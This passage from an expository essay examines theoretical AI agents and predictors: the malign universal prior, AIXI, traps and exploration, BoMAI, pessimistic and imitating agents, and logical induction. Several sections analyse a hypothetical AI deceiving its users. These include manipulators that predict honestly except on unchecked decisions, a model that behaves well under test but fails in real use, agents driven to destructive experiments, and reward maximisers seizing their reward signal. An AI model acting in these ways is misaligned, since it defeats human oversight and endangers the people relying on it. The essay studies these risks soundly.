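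Matolcsi's version avoids the objections about uncomputability, but the agent still needs a reason to believe the 99.9 per cent figure and some idea of what the creators want. One commenter argued that it can have no such idea, because the hypothesis that it is in some simulation or other is compatible with everything. Wyeth replied that if a single simple universe dominates the prior, the agent should expect the creators to have the values of that universe's inhabitants, though these may be very hard to predict in practice. Without the universal prior, there is less reason to expect one universe to dominate. Matolcsi's version also does not use the theorem that Solomonoff induction predicts almost as well as any computable rival, so the theorem cannot support it.

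Wyeth guesses that the universal distribution is probably not malign "in practice". Manipulation would require a simple universe that produces life fairly early and has plenty of computing power, and inhabitants who care a great deal about influencing other universes. Christiano, commenting on Xu's post, likewise thought the problem unlikely to be very important in realistic cases. It arises when a predictor's hypotheses contain agents much more capable than the predictor, which he wanted to avoid for other reasons. Its builders would be making poor use of their computing power, since they could have run something as capable as those agents instead.

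### Good predictions followed by a bad one

In another review of Xu's post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that enough data must eliminate the manipulators, because the error bound applies to them too. If the intended model is 800 bits long, the bound on total squared error is about 280, so manipulators can cause at most about 280 completely wrong predictions. Wentworth added that the bound assumes a computable source of data. It can fail if the predictor's forecasts affect what happens next, for example because people act on them.

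Christiano replied that manipulators need only be able to recognise some important decisions on which the users get no feedback. They can then predict honestly everywhere else. They lose no weight for a wrong answer to a question that nobody ever checks, and a single wrong answer can be enough if it leads to a catastrophe before anyone can correct the predictor.

This part of the argument holds without a civilisation or an uncomputable prior. Suppose two models give the same answers to a million test questions and differ only on a kind of question the test leaves out. The test gives no evidence for one over the other, so whichever model the training method was more likely to produce beforehand is still the more likely one. The model that fails on the omitted questions may have no aims and may simply have learned a rule that works only on the test. But if it has aims and can tell tests from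 real use, its failures will come where they do the most harm.

By the time Xu wrote, Christiano had also described the priors of neural networks as a safety problem in their own right. He wrote that fitting a network implicitly uses a "wrong" prior, which makes networks need more data and generalise in ways that people would not endorse. He suspected that the harm would be uneven, because some agents with simple goals would never have to answer the questions on which the prior does worst, while a system meant to help people might have to answer them all the time. Evidence about what trained networks learn can confirm or refute this, but it cannot test claims about the length of a civilisation's program.

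As a defence, the predictor could compare several hypotheses and ask a person whenever they disagree. Christiano noted that this works only if a good hypothesis has enough weight to be included. If the predictor excludes every hypothesis with less than a billionth of the top hypothesis's weight, a good one must be within 30 bits of the top. The intended model in the example is 330 bits behind, so it would never be included. A developer who compares a few separately trained networks does not face this kind of gap, but the comparison fails if all the networks have learned the same wrong rule.

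Checking some answers at random also helps, but only against errors that people can later correct. The users of the sealed-room predictor could let one thinker in ten finish the year and compare the result with the prediction. If the model gave a single false answer, there would be a nine in ten chance that nobody checked it. Even if it were checked, the users would discover the error a year after acting on it.

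## Agents that act optimally only in the limit

Unlike a predictor's forecasts, an agent's actions determine what it will observe next and which choices it will still have. Marcus Hutter's AIXI extends Solomonoff induction to the harder problem of choosing actions. People use AIXI and its successors to argue both that advanced AI will be dangerous and that it can be made safe, and most of the theorems behind these arguments are about behavior in the limit.

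### AIXI and its computable version

At each step an agent chooses an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. Like Solomonoff induction, AIXI starts with the universal prior, here over computable environments, and updates it by Bayes' rule. The value of a policy at step t is the expectation of

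(γ_t · r_t + γ_(t+1) · r_(t+1) + …) / (γ_t + γ_(t+1) + …),

where r is the reward and the discount factors γ make distant rewards count for less. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value, averaged over all environments by weight.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. He offered it partly as a mathematical definition of the AI problem, which he thought nobody had yet defined well.

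No computer can run AIXI, so Hutter also designed a computable version, AIXItl. It considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps to choose an action.

1. Before acting, it goes through all possible proofs of a given length and keeps each program that provably never overstates the reward it can expect.
2. It discards programs longer than l bits.
3. At every step it runs the remaining programs for t steps each. Every program proposes an action and claims an expected reward.
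4. It takes the action with the highest claim.

AIXItl takes on the order of t · 2^l steps to choose one action. Suppose it has to choose a million actions with the 2⁸⁶ operations of a large training run, and each program runs for t = 2³⁰ steps. It can then consider programs of at most l = 36 bits, or less than five bytes. Before its first action, it must also search for proofs, which takes about 10³⁰⁷ steps if the proofs are 1,000 bits long. Hutter concedes that this limits the practical significance of the result. AIXItl may also pass over a program that acts well if a high enough estimate of the program's reward cannot be proved.

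### Six notions of optimality

Changing the reference machine changes Solomonoff induction's error bound only by a constant. Something similar holds for AIXI's predictions of what its own actions will lead to, but it may never learn what other actions would have led to. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) examines the notions of optimality proposed for such agents and finds a fault in each.

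| Notion | What it requires | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality in the true environment | No policy earns more there | The agent has to know the environment in advance |
| Pareto optimality | No other policy does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere | Every policy qualifies |
| Balanced Pareto optimality | The highest average reward, weighted by the universal prior | The winner depends on the reference machine |
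| Self-optimisation | The agent approaches the optimum across a class of environments if any policy can | Does not apply to the class of all computable environments |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | The shortfall against the best policy tends to zero | No deterministic policy achieves it |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | The average shortfall tends to zero | AIXI lacks it, and an agent can achieve it inside a trap |

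Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, and a short proof shows that every other policy is too. Suppose policies A and B choose different actions after some history. One computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever after A's action and 0 forever after B's. A does better there, so B does not dominate it. The argument applies to any policy A, including the policy of doing nothing.

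An agent is balanced Pareto optimal exactly when it gets the highest score on a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. AIXI gets the highest score if it uses the same reference machine as the test. If the machines differ, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, can also score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the test uses a suitable machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

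Their entry for strong asymptotic optimality is now out of date. They considered only deterministic policies, and four years later Inq, which decides at random when to explore, achieved strong asymptotic optimality.

### A prior that keeps AIXI obedient

Leike and Hutter construct a *dogmatic prior*, which makes AIXI follow almost any policy we choose. They start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and a computable policy π, then add an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, and gives zero reward forever once the agent does anything else. The new prior gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2.

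While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights, and ν keeps a probability of 1/(1 + ε). AIXI can therefore expect to earn at most ε/(1 + ε) by leaving π, which is less than ε. It stays with π as long as it expects π to earn more than ε.

With a dogmatic prior and ε = 0.01, AIXI will follow any policy that it expects to earn more than 1 per cent of the maximum reward, and it will never find out that another policy earns 99 per cent. Leike and Hutter describe a prediction task that gives a reward of 1 for each correct bit. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI get only every third bit right there, which is worse than random guessing.

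The reference machine behind this prior is not very unusual. For ε = 0.01, an interpreter for the ordinary machine takes only 7 bits on the new one. An interpreter for the new machine on the ordinary one has to contain π, but it is short if π is simple. The same change of prior would add less than 3 to Solomonoff induction's bound on total squared error. A predictor sees what happens whatever it forecast, so the data correct its prior, whereas AIXI would have to disobey π to get evidence that disobeying is harmless.

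Leike and Hutter's other bad prior is for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. It scrambles the agent's actions with m random bits, so the agent's observations don't depend on its choices and every policy is optimal. The machine that defines this prior is more contrived, since all its programs are longer than m bits and a longer lifetime requires a different machine.

An agent that cares only about its next reward is immune, because it has no reason to fear zero reward later. A Bayesian agent also becomes optimal if every state of the environment remains reachable from every other and the agent looks further and further ahead. For AIXI in general, the result shows that no theorem can rule out dogmatic behaviour without restricting the machine, but it does not show that a machine someone would naturally choose produces such behaviour.

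### Exploration

AIXI can stop exploring even without a contrived prior. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second has a prior probability of one half of always giving 0. Otherwise, it gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. Rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step.

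At the start, trying the second action once raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But suppose the agent tries it at step 100 and gets no reward. The probability that the second action will ever give a reward is now 1 in 103. Another attempt is worth at most about 0.455, compared with 0.5 for the first action, so the agent never tries again. If the second action starts giving rewards at step 101, the agent misses half the available reward from then on.

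To get asymptotic optimality, theorists add exploration. In 2016 Jan Leike, Tor Lattimore and co-authors analysed Thompson sampling, a method from the 1930s, in general environments. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again, waiting longer between draws as time goes on. The true environment's probability never tends to zero, so the agent draws it infinitely often and learns how much the best policy for that environment earns. Sometimes the agent draws a false environment in which another policy would earn more, tries that policy and discovers the mistake. As Cohen and colleagues explain, the agent tests bad policies less and less often, which makes it weakly asymptotically optimal.

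This may take a very long time. If the true environment has a probability of 2^(−100), and the data gathered so far do not favour it, the agent draws it about once in 10³⁰ attempts. Simpler exploration may not work at all. For example, an agent that acts at random with probability 1/t at step t can miss features of the environment that appear only at exponentially growing intervals.

### Traps

A trap is a part of the environment that an agent cannot leave and where its reward stays low. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, shows why traps are difficult with a pair of environments. In one, action *a* gives a reward of 1 at every step and action *b* leads to zero reward forever. In the other, the actions are reversed. In at least one of the two environments, an agent that doesn't know which one it is in has a probability of at least one half of entering the trap with its first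 action. No algorithm can therefore guarantee a small total loss in both.

An agent can still be asymptotically optimal because the criterion doesn't count damage already done. It can even achieve the weak form by entering a trap, since the best policy inside may be very easy to find.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that in environments that keep offering ways to be destroyed, an asymptotically optimal agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. By "incapacitated" they mean that recognisable opportunities for the agent to destroy itself eventually stop arising. The proof for strong asymptotic optimality goes as follows.

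1. Suppose the agent keeps returning to a cliff but jumps only nine times in its whole existence.
2. Some computable environment matches the true one in every observation so far, but rewards the tenth jump with the maximum forever.
3. In that environment, the agent falls short of the optimum every time it stands at the cliff and does not jump, so it is not asymptotically optimal.
4. The same argument applies to any number of jumps and any other sequence of actions, so the agent must try everything infinitely often.
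5. If each attempt destroys it with a probability of at least p, it survives n attempts with a probability of at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which tends to zero.

If each attempt has a probability p = 1 per cent of being fatal, the chance of surviving 459 attempts is below 1 per cent. The theorem does not give a rate, and its proof assumes that no policy can earn nearly the maximum forever in the true environment. For the known asymptotically optimal agents, the conclusion holds even without this assumption.

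Without a rate, the theorem is weak evidence that advanced AI systems will conduct catastrophic experiments. It also does not apply to AIXI, which may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable. People also sensibly leave many questions open because testing them is too dangerous, such as a child's question of whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough.

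The theorem is a much better reason not to aim for asymptotic optimality, since an agent that must try everything will also try what its designers most want it to avoid. Kosoy's two environments support a similar warning without relying on long-run behavior, because ruin can occur on the first step.

### Safety that arrives eventually

An agent can reduce the danger by letting a mentor explore for it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee, which hands control to a mentor when it expects to learn enough from watching. In the limit, Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control tends to zero. Neither result includes a rate of convergence. In a small simulated grid with traps, Mentee did better than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents while handing over control for about 7 per cent of its steps. Mentee is not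 guaranteed to avoid disaster when it acts on its own judgment.

A different worry is that a capable agent might seize control of its own reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI that is designed to have no incentive to do so. BoMAI exchanges text with a human operator in a sealed room. It is built to maximize only its reward in the current episode, and opening the door ends the episode. By the time its actions can affect the outside world, its reward for that episode is fixed.

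A loophole remains because BoMAI might come to believe that its reward is whatever the computer's memory contains, and that somebody outside could later change the memory. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, this model predicts as well as the true one. The designers therefore give less weight to models that need more memory to simulate an episode. A model that uses ℓ cells has a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is less than 1. They assume that any accurate model with an incentive to influence the outside world needs more memory than the true model. Under this assumption, the probability that BoMAI plans only with harmless models from some episode onwards tends to 1 as β tends to zero.

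The results about BoMAI differ in how much they fix:

- The squares of its probabilities of consulting a human mentor have a finite expected sum, so the probability falls, roughly speaking, faster than 1/√i, where i is the number of the episode.
- Its reward eventually reaches at least the mentor's level, with no rate.
- Its models eventually become harmless, again with no rate.

The third result is the one that matters for safety, but it gives no date by which it takes effect. This is a serious gap because BoMAI may plan with a harmful model before then.

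Making β smaller may also lengthen the wait. Suppose β is 1/2 and an accurate simulation of the room needs a megabyte, or about eight million cells. The true model then starts with a weight of at most 2^(−8,000,000). BoMAI plans with the single most probable model. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) point out in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that error bounds for such predictors are usually proportional to 1 divided by the true model's weight. Such a bound would allow about 2^(8,000,000) errors.

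The sealed room might still protect people from the first episode onward. The argument for this depends on the room and the rule that ends each episode, and engineers can examine both directly.

### A pessimistic agent

Some safety theorems apply from the first step. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers its most probable models of the world, adding them in order of probability until their total probability reaches a threshold β. It then chooses the policy whose worst-case reward across those models is highest. If a mentor might do much better, or if every policy could lead to zero reward, the mentor acts instead.

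Consider an event E that has never happened, such as the agent deleting every backup of its records. One of its models matches the true environment until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Until E happens, this model predicts exactly as well as the true one, so its weight stays at a fixed fraction c of the true model's weight. If β is close enough to 1, the agent always takes this model into account, and E has a worst-case value of zero. With a probability of at least

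1 − (1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the true model's prior weight, the agent is never the first to cause E. The designers do not have to define E or even think of it.

They do have to choose β, and plausible values are extremely close to 1. If w is 2^(−1000) and c is 2^(−100), a failure probability of at most 1 per cent requires β to be within about 10⁻³³³ of 1. If the mentor first acts alone for a while to give the agent data, w might rise to 0.1, and β would then have to be within about 10⁻³³ of 1. Ordinary experience cannot raise c, because both models fit it equally well.

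The proof does not depend on whether E is harmful, so with the same β the agent probably also won't be the first to cause a beneficial event with an equally short description. It can still improve on its mentor in familiar ways. For example, if the mentor flips a fair coin and heads yields twice as much reward as tails, the agent learns to choose heads more often.

The bound on E applies at all times, but the theorems about usefulness hold only in the limit. The agent's reward eventually reaches at least the mentor's and its requests for help fall toward zero, but the theorems don't bound how long either takes.

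### Imitation with explicit constants

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda obtained finite bounds by giving the agent a narrower task, imitating a demonstrator. Their imitator keeps every model of the demonstrator whose weight passes a threshold set by a number α. It takes each action on its own with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to that action, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. While the true model is among those kept, the imitator is never more than twice as likely as the demonstrator to take a given action at a given step.

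Let w be the true model's prior weight, A the number of possible actions and q the probability of asking at each step. Over all time, the expected sum of q³ is at most

A · (24/w + 12) / α³,

and the true model stays in the set forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. All the constants are explicit. To make the second probability 99 per cent, we need α = w/100, and the first bound then grows as 1/w⁴. With ten actions it is about 2.5 × 10¹² if w is 0.1, and about 6 × 10¹²⁸ if w is 2^(−100).

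In a test by Cohen and colleagues, the imitator asked for help far less often than the bound allows. They simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to fussy clients, with 531,441 possible demonstrators, 17 actions and α = 10⁻¹⁴. If all the demonstrators start with equal weights, the bound on the sum of q³ is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. The sum of q³ over 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768 anyway, so the bound adds nothing here, and the evidence that the imitator needs little help comes entirely from the test.

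Another theorem bounds the probability of a bad event under the imitator, given its probability under the demonstrator, but the bound falls very slowly as the demonstrator's probability falls. With 1,000 steps, ten actions, w = 0.1 and α = 0.001, the theorem guarantees a probability below 1 per cent under the imitator only if the probability under the demonstrator is less than about 10^(−2,700,000). The bound is this weak because small increases in probability can multiply over many steps, so it is not useful for a one-in-a-billion accident. If the demonstrator would never cause an event, though, the imitator cannot cause it either, as long as the true model is in the set.

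These theorems require the demonstrator to match one of the imitator's models exactly. Cohen and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic in many settings and leave approximate matches to later work.

### What a regret bound with an adviser costs

Kosoy's theorem bounds the agent's total loss, counted from the first step and including any loss from traps. The agent may hand any decision to an adviser who never enters a trap and who, in every state, takes the best long-term action with probability greater than ε. The agent begins with N equally likely hypotheses, each describing a finite-state environment and the adviser's behaviour.

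At regular intervals, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and plans to follow the best policy for that hypothesis. It drops hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because the adviser never enters traps. Otherwise, the adviser chooses the action.

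Suppose that the agent discounts the future so that it effectively cares about H steps. If H is large enough, then whichever hypothesis is true, the agent loses at most this fraction of the maximum reward compared with the best policy:

C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (τ + 1) / H]^(1/4).

Here A is the number of actions, τ measures how bad a recoverable mistake is and C is an unspecified constant. The table shows how large H must be for a loss of at most 0.1 if C = 1, ε = 0.1, A = 10 and τ = 9. The agent has at most a 20 per cent chance of making more requests to the adviser than the number in the last column.

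| Hypotheses | Steps needed | Time at one step a second | Requests to the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 × 10⁷ | 3 years | 20,000 |
| 10 | 5 × 10¹² | 146,000 years | 8 million |
| 100 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 290 billion years | 16 billion |

If C is 10, the number of steps grows by a factor of 10,000. It helps somewhat to require only that the loss average at most 0.1 over the ten hypotheses. Kosoy's more detailed theorem then gives about 3 × 10¹⁰ steps with well-chosen settings, or roughly 950 years at one step a second. But with a million hypotheses, about as many as there are 20-bit programs, N⁶ would be 10³⁶.

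These figures are far too large to certify a real system, but a designer can use the formula, unlike a limit theorem, to decide where to direct effort. Raising ε from 0.1 to 0.5, which means finding a much better adviser, reduces the number of steps by 40 per cent. Reducing the hypotheses from ten to five divides it by about 90. The number of steps actually needed may also be much lower, as it was for the imitator.

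The theorem's assumptions are demanding in other ways. Human advisers sometimes walk into traps, and no finite list of hypotheses is likely to contain an exact description of a person. The agent also has to know in advance how far ahead to look, because its settings depend on H.

### Whether advanced agents will behave like AIXI

AIXI treats itself as separate from the world it acts on, which poorly describes an AI system among other AI systems. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, 2025) extends the theory to agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe that includes the agent. If such an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it expects the copy to choose as it does and therefore cooperates, whereas standard game theory recommends defecting.

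The theory requires each agent's hypotheses to include the true universe, which contains other agents as complex as that agent. Meulemans and colleagues meet this requirement with reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the device. They prove that the agents' predictions converge to the truth. The agents also come to act almost optimally given their own beliefs. Applying this to AI systems negotiating for a month would require knowing how many interactions the convergence takes.

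Meulemans and colleagues consider these agents an appealing model of current AI agents, because language models also predict both their own outputs and the responses they receive. But they note that developers usually treat the predictive model only as a starting point and then train it with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earned reward in the past. AIXI instead chooses each action by predicting its consequences. The resemblance is therefore partial, and determining how far it goes requires studying trained systems, since it can't be derived from AIXI's theorems.

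The claim that advanced agents will behave like AIXI is also not very informative without a specific prior, because AIXI with a dogmatic prior may repeat one action forever or do nothing.

A narrower claim is more convincing. An agent that maximises its long-term reward will take control of the reward signal if it correctly believes that it can do so and keep control. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter call this "just the correct way for a reward maximizer to behave". The argument uses no limit theorem, so the lack of a convergence rate does not weaken it. Applying it to a particular system requires evidence that the system maximises reward, looks far enough ahead and expects to succeed. BoMAI has no incentive to take control of the signal if it correctly believes that it cannot affect the outside world before its episode ends. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior for doing nothing would also leave the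 signal alone, as long as it expected some reward for staying idle.

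## Logical induction and optimal estimators: convergence without a usable rate

Solomonoff induction and AIXI are defined with unlimited computing power, so uncertainty about the result of a calculation never arises. Real reasoners often know a program's code but not what it will output, because running it would take too long. This is called logical uncertainty, and an AI system will face it whenever it must act before working out everything that follows from what it knows.

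### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about facts that calculation alone could settle. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. A reasoner who obeys them must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without having calculated it.

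Garrabrant and his co-authors list 17 properties that people have wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty, and their method has the first 12. For example, its probabilities are computable and well calibrated, and they become logically consistent in the limit. If two claims exclude each other, the method learns to give them probabilities that add up to at most 1, even before it can prove or disprove either.

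No computable method can have all 17 properties. This one lacks certainty about general laws, for example. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input. Running the program proves each case, but no proof covers all cases at once. The method learns to expect 0, 1 or 2 on each new input long before the program finishes, but its probability for the general law stays below 1 however many cases it sees. The method also lacks efficiency and any way of choosing which questions to think about.

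### Sentences as shares

The method treats probabilities as prices in a market.

1. A slow program, the *deductive process*, publishes theorems. On day n it might publish every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
2. Each sentence is a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner posts a price for every share each day and must buy or sell at that price. A price of 75 cents means a probability of 75 per cent.
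3. A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell at any given prices. An *efficient* trader takes a number of steps polynomial in n to work out its strategy for day n.
4. To value a trader's holdings, we consider every assignment of true and false to the sentences that fits the theorems published so far and the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". The trader *exploits* the market if its worth never falls below some fixed loss under any of these assignments but can rise without limit.

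A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents, a trader could buy one share a day. Once the theorem was proved, every share would be worth $1, and the trader would gain 50 cents a day forever, having risked only what it spent before the proof.

Traders' orders must vary continuously with the prices. Without this rule, some sentences could have no stable price. For example, suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader could buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more, and would win at any price. If the trader's orders must change gradually, there is a price at which it neither buys nor sells, and the market can use that price.

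Garrabrant and his colleagues use this to construct a logical inductor. They list all efficient traders and combine them into one trader, adding another from the list each day. They limit each trader's losses so that bad traders cannot wipe out the gains of good ones. Each day the algorithm searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. If any trader on the list could gain without limit, the combined trader could too, and the prices prevent that.

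### A bet on a distant digit

Let φ(n) be the sentence "the digit of π in position 10ⁿ is even". The position is 10ⁿ rather than n because an efficient trader can calculate the nth digit on day n. Suppose that half of these digits are even, that no efficient trader can predict them, and that the deductive process reveals the digit in position m on day m. A good reasoner should then price φ(n) at about 50 cents on day n.

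Suppose the price is 70 cents instead. A trader that sells a share receives 70 cents and later owes $1 if the digit is even. On average it gains 20 cents, but it may lose 30. A trader that can risk at most $1 can have three unsettled shares at a time. It sells one on each of the first three days, and these settle on days 10, 100 and 1,000. If it sells another share whenever one of these settles, the next three settle on days 10¹⁰, 10¹⁰⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

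A trader that reinvested its gains could hold more shares, but it would still have to wait for the digits. By day one million, the deductive process has revealed only six of them. Estimating the proportion of even digits to within about five percentage points takes roughly 100 digits, and the hundredth arrives on day 10¹⁰⁰.

Actual prices might improve much sooner, because some traders would treat all digits of π alike and build up wealth by betting on the early ones. But the theorem guarantees only that the price of φ(n) on day n tends to 50 cents.

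### Where the constants are

The algorithm sets prices each day, but a day can take any amount of computation. It finds the prices by brute force, and with 100 sentences priced in whole cents, there are about 10²⁰⁰ price lists to try. Garrabrant and co-authors concede that the algorithm wastes resources and call it "ultimately impractical".

This also affects the claim that a logical inductor outpaces deduction. For any sequence of theorems that a program can write down efficiently, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to $1, however long its proof is. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. But the inductor saves time only if it reaches day n in fewer steps than the proof would take. In the π example, suppose the search on day n covers only n sentences. There are then about 10²ⁿ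 price lists, while calculating the digit takes somewhat more than 10ⁿ steps, so calculating it is faster for all but the smallest n. The inductor has a real advantage only on sequences whose proofs grow in length much faster than its running time.

The list of traders hides two more constants. Trader number k cannot affect prices before day k, and its influence is proportional to 2⁻ᵏ. Vanessa Kosoy worked out what this implies for a close relative of the algorithm. If trader k never risks more than b dollars, and the designers split the weight among possible budgets in the same halving pattern, its total gain is at most

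2^(k + b + 1) dollars.

For trader number 20 with a budget of $1, this is about $4 million, equivalent to about 20 million shares mispriced by 20 cents each. But if the list orders programs by length, a trader with a 20-bit program is roughly number one million. It joins on about day one million, and its gain can reach 10^301,030 dollars.

A designer can improve on this by giving a trader with an L-bit program a weight of 2^(−L). This lowers the 20-bit trader's limit to about $4 million, but a 100-bit trader's limit would still be about $5 × 10³⁰.

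### Why nobody can calculate the waiting time

The probability that a logical inductor assigns to each sentence eventually settles, but a short proof shows that no program can calculate the settling time of every sentence.

1. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence, a day after which the price stays within 25 cents of its final value.
2. The final price is $1 for a provable sentence and zero for a disprovable one. On the calculated day, the first therefore costs at least 75 cents and the second at most 25.
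3. By looking up that price, we could build a program S that answers every sentence with "yes" or "no". It would say yes to all provable sentences and no to all disprovable ones.
4. Now write a program q that runs S on the sentence "q outputs 0". If S answers yes, q outputs 1. If S answers no, q outputs 0.
5. If S answers yes, running q proves the sentence false. If S answers no, running q proves it true. S is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

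The proof assumes only that the prices are computable and tend to $1 for theorems and $0 for disprovable sentences. Every other computable method with that property has the same limitation, so the limitation is no reason to prefer one of them to logical induction. The proof also does not rule out bounds on the waiting time for narrower classes of sentences, such as those about digits of π.

### The argument over eventual results

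The best-known debate about what such a theorem is worth took place in the comments on *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*. Tarn Fletcher posted the link on behalf of the critique's author, who joined the discussion as Rob. Rob's main objection was that the definition of exploitation separates traders who can gain without limit from those who cannot, but does not measure how quickly the market corrects a mistake.

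Kosoy replied that the same is true of half of theoretical computer science. In her view, logical induction was never meant as a practical algorithm, and it is valuable because it proves that a computable procedure can have these properties. She compared it to a basic theorem of statistical learning, which guarantees that choosing the rule with the fewest errors on the data works in the limit for suitable classes of rules. Finding that rule exactly is computationally intractable for neural networks, so people use gradient descent, which works although nobody has fully explained why.

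Her example supports the claim that a good approximation can exist, but engineers learned that gradient descent works by measuring its errors on new data.

Another commenter, Alex, thought logical induction was less encouraging than most asymptotic results. He argued that an asymptotic result is encouraging only if results of its kind usually come with good performance at finite sizes. By that standard, a polynomial-time algorithm is encouraging even if the exponent is 12, but an exponential algorithm for a problem that provably has no polynomial one is not. He grouped logical induction with the exponential algorithm, citing the argument about waiting times. The paper also proves that prices become reasonable in various ways before they settle, but Alex pointed out that these results also hold only "eventually".

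Rob then argued that if someone stopped adding traders after an astronomically large number, all the paper's guarantees would fail, yet nobody alive would ever see a different price. Kosoy answered that the guarantees would survive for the traders already on the list, and that each theorem about a particular sequence needs only one trader for each level of accuracy. Rob replied that almost all of the infinitely many guarantees would still be lost. Both are right, but Rob's example shows that performance in any period that matters depends on which traders come early, and that the rest of the list contributes nothing to it.

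They disagreed about whether the order was a fault of the theory. Kosoy compared the problem to fitting a curve to data, where trying simple polynomials before complicated ones works because real curves tend to be smooth. An inductor could likewise try simple traders first. Rob agreed that a good order might produce a useful algorithm, but thought the algorithm's success would then come from the order, and the logical induction criterion would explain little of it. He gave the example of finding where a function equals zero. Newton's method converges, usually very quickly, but so does testing every fraction in an arbitrary order, so convergence alone doesn't distinguish a good method from a useless one.

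Sam Eisenstat explained why we can't require a date after which no trader makes a large profit. If exactly one of 1,000 sentences is true and nothing shows which, at least one of them costs no more than a tenth of a cent per dollar of payout, and by symmetry the true one probably costs about that. Some possible trader has a program that happens to name the true sentence, and it multiplies its money by about 1,000. Such groups of sentences never run out, so however late the date, another trader can do the same.

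Eisenstat wrote that one can ask for a limit on how much each trader can ever gain, which the algorithm already has. As in Solomonoff induction, this limit bounds the number of mistakes but not when they occur. He also pointed out that a single efficient trader can enforce a great many patterns at once, so doing well against even a few traders is quite demanding.

Eisenstat's argument rebuts the demand for a common deadline, but his alternative helps little when a single mistake can be disastrous. The limit also grows exponentially with the length of the trader's program, even with sensible weights. In his last reply, Rob took the difficulty as a sign that the framework itself was wrong. He suggested that the criterion might serve as a sanity check, although it might even exclude methods that perform well at finite times. Eisenstat himself doubted that any practical algorithm would look much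 like a logical inductor, because finding prices that satisfy all the traders is so hard.

### Optimal polynomial-time estimators

In 2016 Kosoy and Alexander Appel approached the problem through average performance. Their estimators answer questions drawn at random from a known distribution, and the standard is squared error. If f(x) is the true answer to question x, an estimator P is optimal if, for every polynomial-time rival Q,

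E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε,

where ε is an error term that vanishes in a specified sense.

Suppose each question is whether a randomly chosen distant digit of π is even, and f(x) is 1 for yes and 0 for no. If half the digits are even and no polynomial-time method can predict which, an estimator that always answers 0.7 has an average squared error of 0.29. Always answering 0.5 gives an error of 0.25, so the first estimator is not optimal unless ε is at least 0.04. If somebody found a fast way to guess parity correctly 60 per cent of the time, answers of 0.6 and 0.4 would lower the error to 0.24, and an optimal estimator would have to match that.

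This standard is easier to apply than inexploitability because anyone with a set of answered questions can measure squared error. An optimal estimator is also calibrated in a strong sense, since no polynomial-time test can find a pattern in its errors that would let someone correct them by much.

For a general problem, Kosoy and Appel's proof that an optimal estimator exists allows the estimator a short string of extra information for each problem size, and there may be no practical way to find that string. The estimator doesn't need the string if a program can efficiently generate questions together with their answers, because the program can then supply as many solved examples as the estimator needs. For example, a program can multiply two random primes and ask for the last digit of the smaller one, but nobody knows how to generate solved examples efficiently for distant digits of π.

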